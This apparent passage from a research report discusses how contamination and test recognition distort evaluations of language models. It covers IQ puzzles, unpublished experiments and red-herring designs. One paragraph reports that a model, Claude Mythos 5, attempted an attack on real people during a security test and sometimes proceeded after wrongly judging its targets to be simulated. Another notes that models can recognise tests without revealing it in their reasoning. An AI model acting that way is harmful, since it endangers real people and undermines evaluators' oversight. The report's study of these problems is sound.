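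One remedy is to tell the model in both conditions that it is taking a personality test. Recognition should then be about equally common in both, which makes the remaining difference easier to interpret. But the scores then describe how the model behaves when it has been told about the test, which may differ from its behaviour in ordinary use. Bose's unnamed condition is meant to prevent recognition, but the model may still recognise the experiment without its name. A model that treated the line questions as a possible trick might answer them correctly for that reason.

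Researchers could check by copying each session after the last answer and asking the copy what the task was for. This would leave the original answers untouched, but the copy's reply might be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a security test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In some cases it also went ahead with an attack that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

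Checking a model's reasoning for mentions of a test also has limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A model may recognise a new questionnaire as a test even if its reasoning never mentions one.

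## Material kept out of training data: offline puzzles and unpublished experiments

New stories, puzzles and experiments protect against memorized answers only if the model hasn't seen them. A researcher can argue either that nobody ever published the material or that it first appeared after the model's training data ended.

### Never published, or published too late

To show that nobody published an item, a researcher has to account for every copy, including any that a colleague pasted into a chatbot. A web search helps a little. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions for AI systems, excluded any question whose answer was available online, according to the University of Delaware. But developers may also train on licensed or private text that no search engine covers.

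To argue from dates that a model has not seen an item, a researcher needs to know when the item first became public, which may be the date of a preprint, a talk or a registered study plan rather than the journal article. The researcher also needs the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer added no more text. Many developers state one, but it often describes only the main stage of training. Suppose a developer states a cutoff of January, a researcher posts a new questionnaire in March, and the developer then trains the model further on conversations collected in May. Some of those conversations could contain the questionnaire. The developer may also update the model later under the same name. If the model can search the web during the test, the cutoff does not prevent it from finding the item.

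Researchers can check the training data only for fully open models, which Conde and colleagues say perform worse than commercial and open-weight ones.

### A public puzzle test and an offline one

TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott, regularly gives language models two sets of visual puzzles. One is Mensa Norway's public online test, in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. The other is a set that Lott says was never online. The site converts both results to an IQ scale, on which people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

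The table combines model scores from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* (April 2025) with the approximate top scores from Jaš's *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (2025).

| | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, May 2024 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro, puzzles as text, April 2025 | 122 | 107 | 15 |
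| o1 Pro, puzzles as images, April 2025 | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| o3, April 2025 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Best model, September 2025 | 140 | 125 | 15 |

The gap between the best scores was about 15 points in September 2025, slightly more than in May 2024. Jaš suggests that contamination may explain why scores rose faster on the public test, but the difference is small, about 60 points against 55.

In 2026 the public test became too easy to give a good measure of the gap between the best model's public and offline scores. The test gives people scores only from 85 to 145, according to the test-preparation site WikiJob, but CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that TrackingAI scored GPT-5.4 Pro at 150 in April. That is above the test's range, so TrackingAI must convert raw scores to IQ differently, at least at the top. Once a model gets nearly every public puzzle right,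 its public score can hardly rise, so progress on the offline set will shrink the gap even if memory helps on the public test as much as before.

### How precise is a score from 35 puzzles?

The public test has 35 questions. Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024), a summary of one of Lott's posts, reports that ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, which Lott converted to an IQ of 85. If 35 right answers earn an IQ of 145 and the score rises evenly between 13 and 35, each additional right answer adds about 2.7 points. Each may add more near the top of the scale. In a 1985 introduction to another IQ test, adapted in *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, Scot Morris wrote that the difference between 145 and 150 may be only one or two questions.

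On this scale, o3's public score of 136 means about 32 right answers. If the offline set also has 35 questions, 116 means about 24. The 35 puzzles are a sample of all the puzzles someone could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error of the number of right answers is approximately

*√(n × p × (1 − p))*

where n is the number of questions and p is the share answered correctly. This gives 1.7 questions for the public test and 2.7 for the offline one, or about 4.5 and 7.5 IQ points. The standard error of the gap is then √(4.5² + 7.5²), or about 8.7 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for o3's 20-point gap runs from about 3 to 37.

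TrackingAI averages each model's seven most recent attempts, but this helps only with puzzles that the model doesn't answer consistently. If o3 solves the same 32 puzzles every time, seven attempts give no more information than one. Using more puzzles would narrow the interval, to about 8 to 32 if the offline set has 100 questions, as CryptoSlate reports. The question count needs confirmation, because the same article describes a prompt with four answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", which wouldn't work for a pattern puzzle.

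### Are the two sets equally hard?

Even a precise gap would measure memory only if the two sets were equally hard. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* states that the offline set was designed to match the Mensa test in difficulty, but CryptoSlate's 2026 article calls the offline set harder. CryptoSlate had earlier complained that TrackingAI didn't explain how it converts answers to IQ scores. If the offline set were hard enough to lower scores by 10 IQ points, difficulty rather than memory would explain half of o3's gap. Giving both sets to the same few hundred people, none of whom had practised on the public one, would show whether they are equally hard for humans.

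If difficulty alone explained the gaps, they should be roughly the same for all the models. The gaps for models given the puzzles as text range from 9 to 31 points, but their standard errors are about 9 to 11 points, so they could easily differ this much by chance. GPT-4o's gap is also hard to interpret. If each puzzle has six options, guessing would earn about 65 on this scale, so its offline score of 64 may just reflect guessing.

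The result hardest to explain by memory is that o1 Pro, when given the puzzles as images, did better on the offline set than on the public one. The public puzzles are pictures, so a model that had memorised them should benefit at least as much from seeing the originals as from reading descriptions, which were new when Lott began testing. Memory could still help with the text version if the model had learned the answer key by question number, or if the descriptions had since leaked. But the difference between o1 Pro's scores on the two sets of images has a standard error of about 11 points, so it may be noise.

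It would be better to write all the puzzles first, then publish a random half. The halves would differ in difficulty only by chance, and researchers could calculate how large that difference is likely to be. TrackingAI couldn't do this because the Mensa test already existed.

### Predicting experiments that nobody had published

A model may have memorized the answers to pattern puzzles, or the published results of the experiments on people that it is asked to predict. People are the subjects of those experiments, so the model's own tendencies matter only if they distort its predictions.

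For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects (differences in answers between people who received different versions of a survey). They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each version and used the difference between the simulated answers as the predicted effect.

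The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 when they analysed only the studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Memory of published results therefore can't explain the model's success on these studies.

It would be wrong to infer from the higher figure that memory played no part in the other predictions. A correlation depends on how much the effects vary as well as on how accurate the predictions are. For well-calibrated predictions, it is

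*r = √(1 − e² / s²)*

where e is the typical size of the errors and s is the standard deviation of the true effects. With errors of 2 percentage points, r is 0.87 if the effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, but only 0.75 if it is 3. Unpublished studies with more varied effects could therefore produce a higher correlation even if the model predicted them slightly less accurately. Comparing the errors directly would avoid this problem. The 476 effects also come from only 70 experiments, about seven each, so they are far from independent.

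An experiment should count as unpublished only if no study plan, conference abstract or journal article about it has been released. A study plan or abstract can disclose which result the researchers expect, and this would give a model trained on it a useful hint even without any of the data.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested predictions of 346 further effects from nine megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Later work, such as Chen, Hu and Lu's *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), turned to experiments in everyday settings. If these experiments have already been published, researchers again have to ask whether the model's training data included the results.

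A model that has never read about an experiment could still give human-like responses to it, because it may have learned from thousands of older studies how people tend to respond. This knowledge is useful for forecasting an experiment's results, but it makes the results harder to interpret when the model is the participant. If GPT-4 can predict how people will respond in an unpublished study, it can also produce those responses when asked to take part.

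### The same problem in both conditions

Another approach is to leave memory in place and compare conditions that it affects equally. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The median problem was 226 words long, and the median red herring added 37. Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and ran all four versions of each problem five times at temperature 0, which produced 45,402 scored answers.

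The models solved 58.7 per cent of the problems without the red herring. Adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7.6 to 17.6), and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't detectably reduce the red herring's effect.

Akimitsu argues that anything a model remembers about a problem is present in both versions and so drops out of the difference:

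*(ability + memory + effect of passage) − (ability + memory) = effect of passage*

As Akimitsu says, this approach works around contamination rather than testing for it. It works if memory adds the same amount to both scores, because subtracting one from the other then removes its effect. If the passage changes how much memory adds, some of that effect remains in the difference.

Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of unfamiliar problems, but 35 per cent when they contain a red herring. Suppose it has also memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the test problems.

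| | Without passage | With passage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems memorised | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 30% memorised, and the model recalls them all | 65% | 54.5% | 10.5 points |
| 30% memorised, and the passage blocks half the recall | 65% | 44.75% | 20.25 points |

In the second row, the passage can't lower the score on problems the model answers from memory, so the measured loss is too small. In the third, the passage also makes some familiar problems harder to recognise, so the measured loss is too large. A researcher couldn't tell from the difference alone which had happened.

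Akimitsu's results show a similar distortion at the bottom of the scale. Among problems with a difficulty rating, about a fifth of the model-problem pairs had a score of zero even before the red herring was added, so adding it couldn't lower the score. Excluding these pairs raises the average drop in score from 12.6 to 17.1 points. Problems that a model always answers from memory would also make the average drop smaller.

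Akimitsu kept the problems private, so memory of their exact text is unlikely to matter much here. But the experiment does not fully support Akimitsu's conclusion that a red herring separates recalling a pattern from working out an answer, because an irrelevant paragraph can also mislead a student who derives every answer from first principles. Connecting the loss with recall would require problems that some models had seen and others had not.

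The same design can help with personality questionnaires. Salecha and colleagues gave models the same items one at a time or in batches. If memorization affected each item equally in both formats, its effect would have cancelled out in the comparison. The design can't correct for memorization in the classic experiments. For example, GPT models have learned from textbooks that people choose differently in the disease problem when the options are worded as deaths. That result is itself a difference between conditions, so subtracting one condition from the other doesn't remove it.

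### What secrecy costs

Private items are hard for outsiders to check. People without access to TrackingAI's offline puzzles cannot look for ambiguous puzzles, wrong answers in the key or close copies of published puzzles. Akimitsu compromises by publishing the design, grading rules, code and result tables, and sharing the problems with researchers who agree not to republish them or train on them. Akimitsu states that the problems appear in no public source "in their current form", but other researchers would need to read them to judge how much they resemble textbook exercises.

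Testing a commercial model also means sending it the items. Akimitsu's problems went through OpenRouter to the companies that ran the models. The models taking the exam never saw the verified answers and worked solutions, but two judge models received them for grading: xAI's Grok 4.3, which graded most of the responses, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which regraded a sample of 2,750. Whether a company stores such requests or trains on them depends on its terms and on its compliance with them, and a researcher can't verify that compliance.

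Researchers can avoid some of this exposure. A fixed rule graded 7,434 of Akimitsu's responses without a judge model, and questionnaires and multiple-choice puzzles never need one. For open-ended answers, such as stories about a picture, researchers can run an open-weight judge on their own computers. They can also run the models being tested there if those are open-weight, and try out prompts on practice items before sending the private ones anywhere.

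Publishing the items lets everyone check them, but it also means later models could be trained on them. The generated inkblots came with a request not to do this, which nobody can enforce. Puzzles generated by rule are at least easy to replace.

### Item banks and their limits

Developers of tests for people have dealt with leaked items for decades. Large testing programmes keep a bank of many more items than one test needs, limit how often each appears, and retire those that have become too familiar. They include new items unscored in live tests to measure their difficulty before counting them. Different versions of a test share some items so that the programme can adjust for a version that is harder.

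Smaller tests have fewer protections. According to Mensa Norway's *IQ testing*, the online test that TrackingAI uses is similar to the organisation's supervised test and may be used for practice, but only the supervised test counts for membership. The host of *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* withdrew one test, citing what had appeared in "high-visibility public forums".

For language models, rotation has to follow model releases. Once a question enters a model's training data, every copy of that model may have learned it, and so may later models trained on the same data, whereas a leaked exam question helps only the people who find it. The shared items that link two versions of a test are especially vulnerable because providers have received them most often. If a new model has memorized them, the new version of the test will look harder than it is, and the adjustment will wrongly raise the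 model's score.

A researcher could instead write 400 items, give them all to people, and use 40 for each generation of models. That would last ten generations. If the share of people who answer an item correctly varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two random sets of 40 will typically differ in difficulty by

*20 × √(2 / 40) ≈ 4.5 points*

The researcher can use the human scores to choose better-matched sets, at least for people. This takes a lot of work for a short questionnaire, and 400 good statements about extraversion would start to repeat one another.

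Retired items could still be used to test how publication affects scores. A researcher with 200 retired items could publish a random half with the answers, then give all 200 to the next generation of models. Providers would have received both halves before, so a higher score on the published half would show the effect of publication rather than of all exposure. For a model that gets about 70 per cent right, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a large effect.
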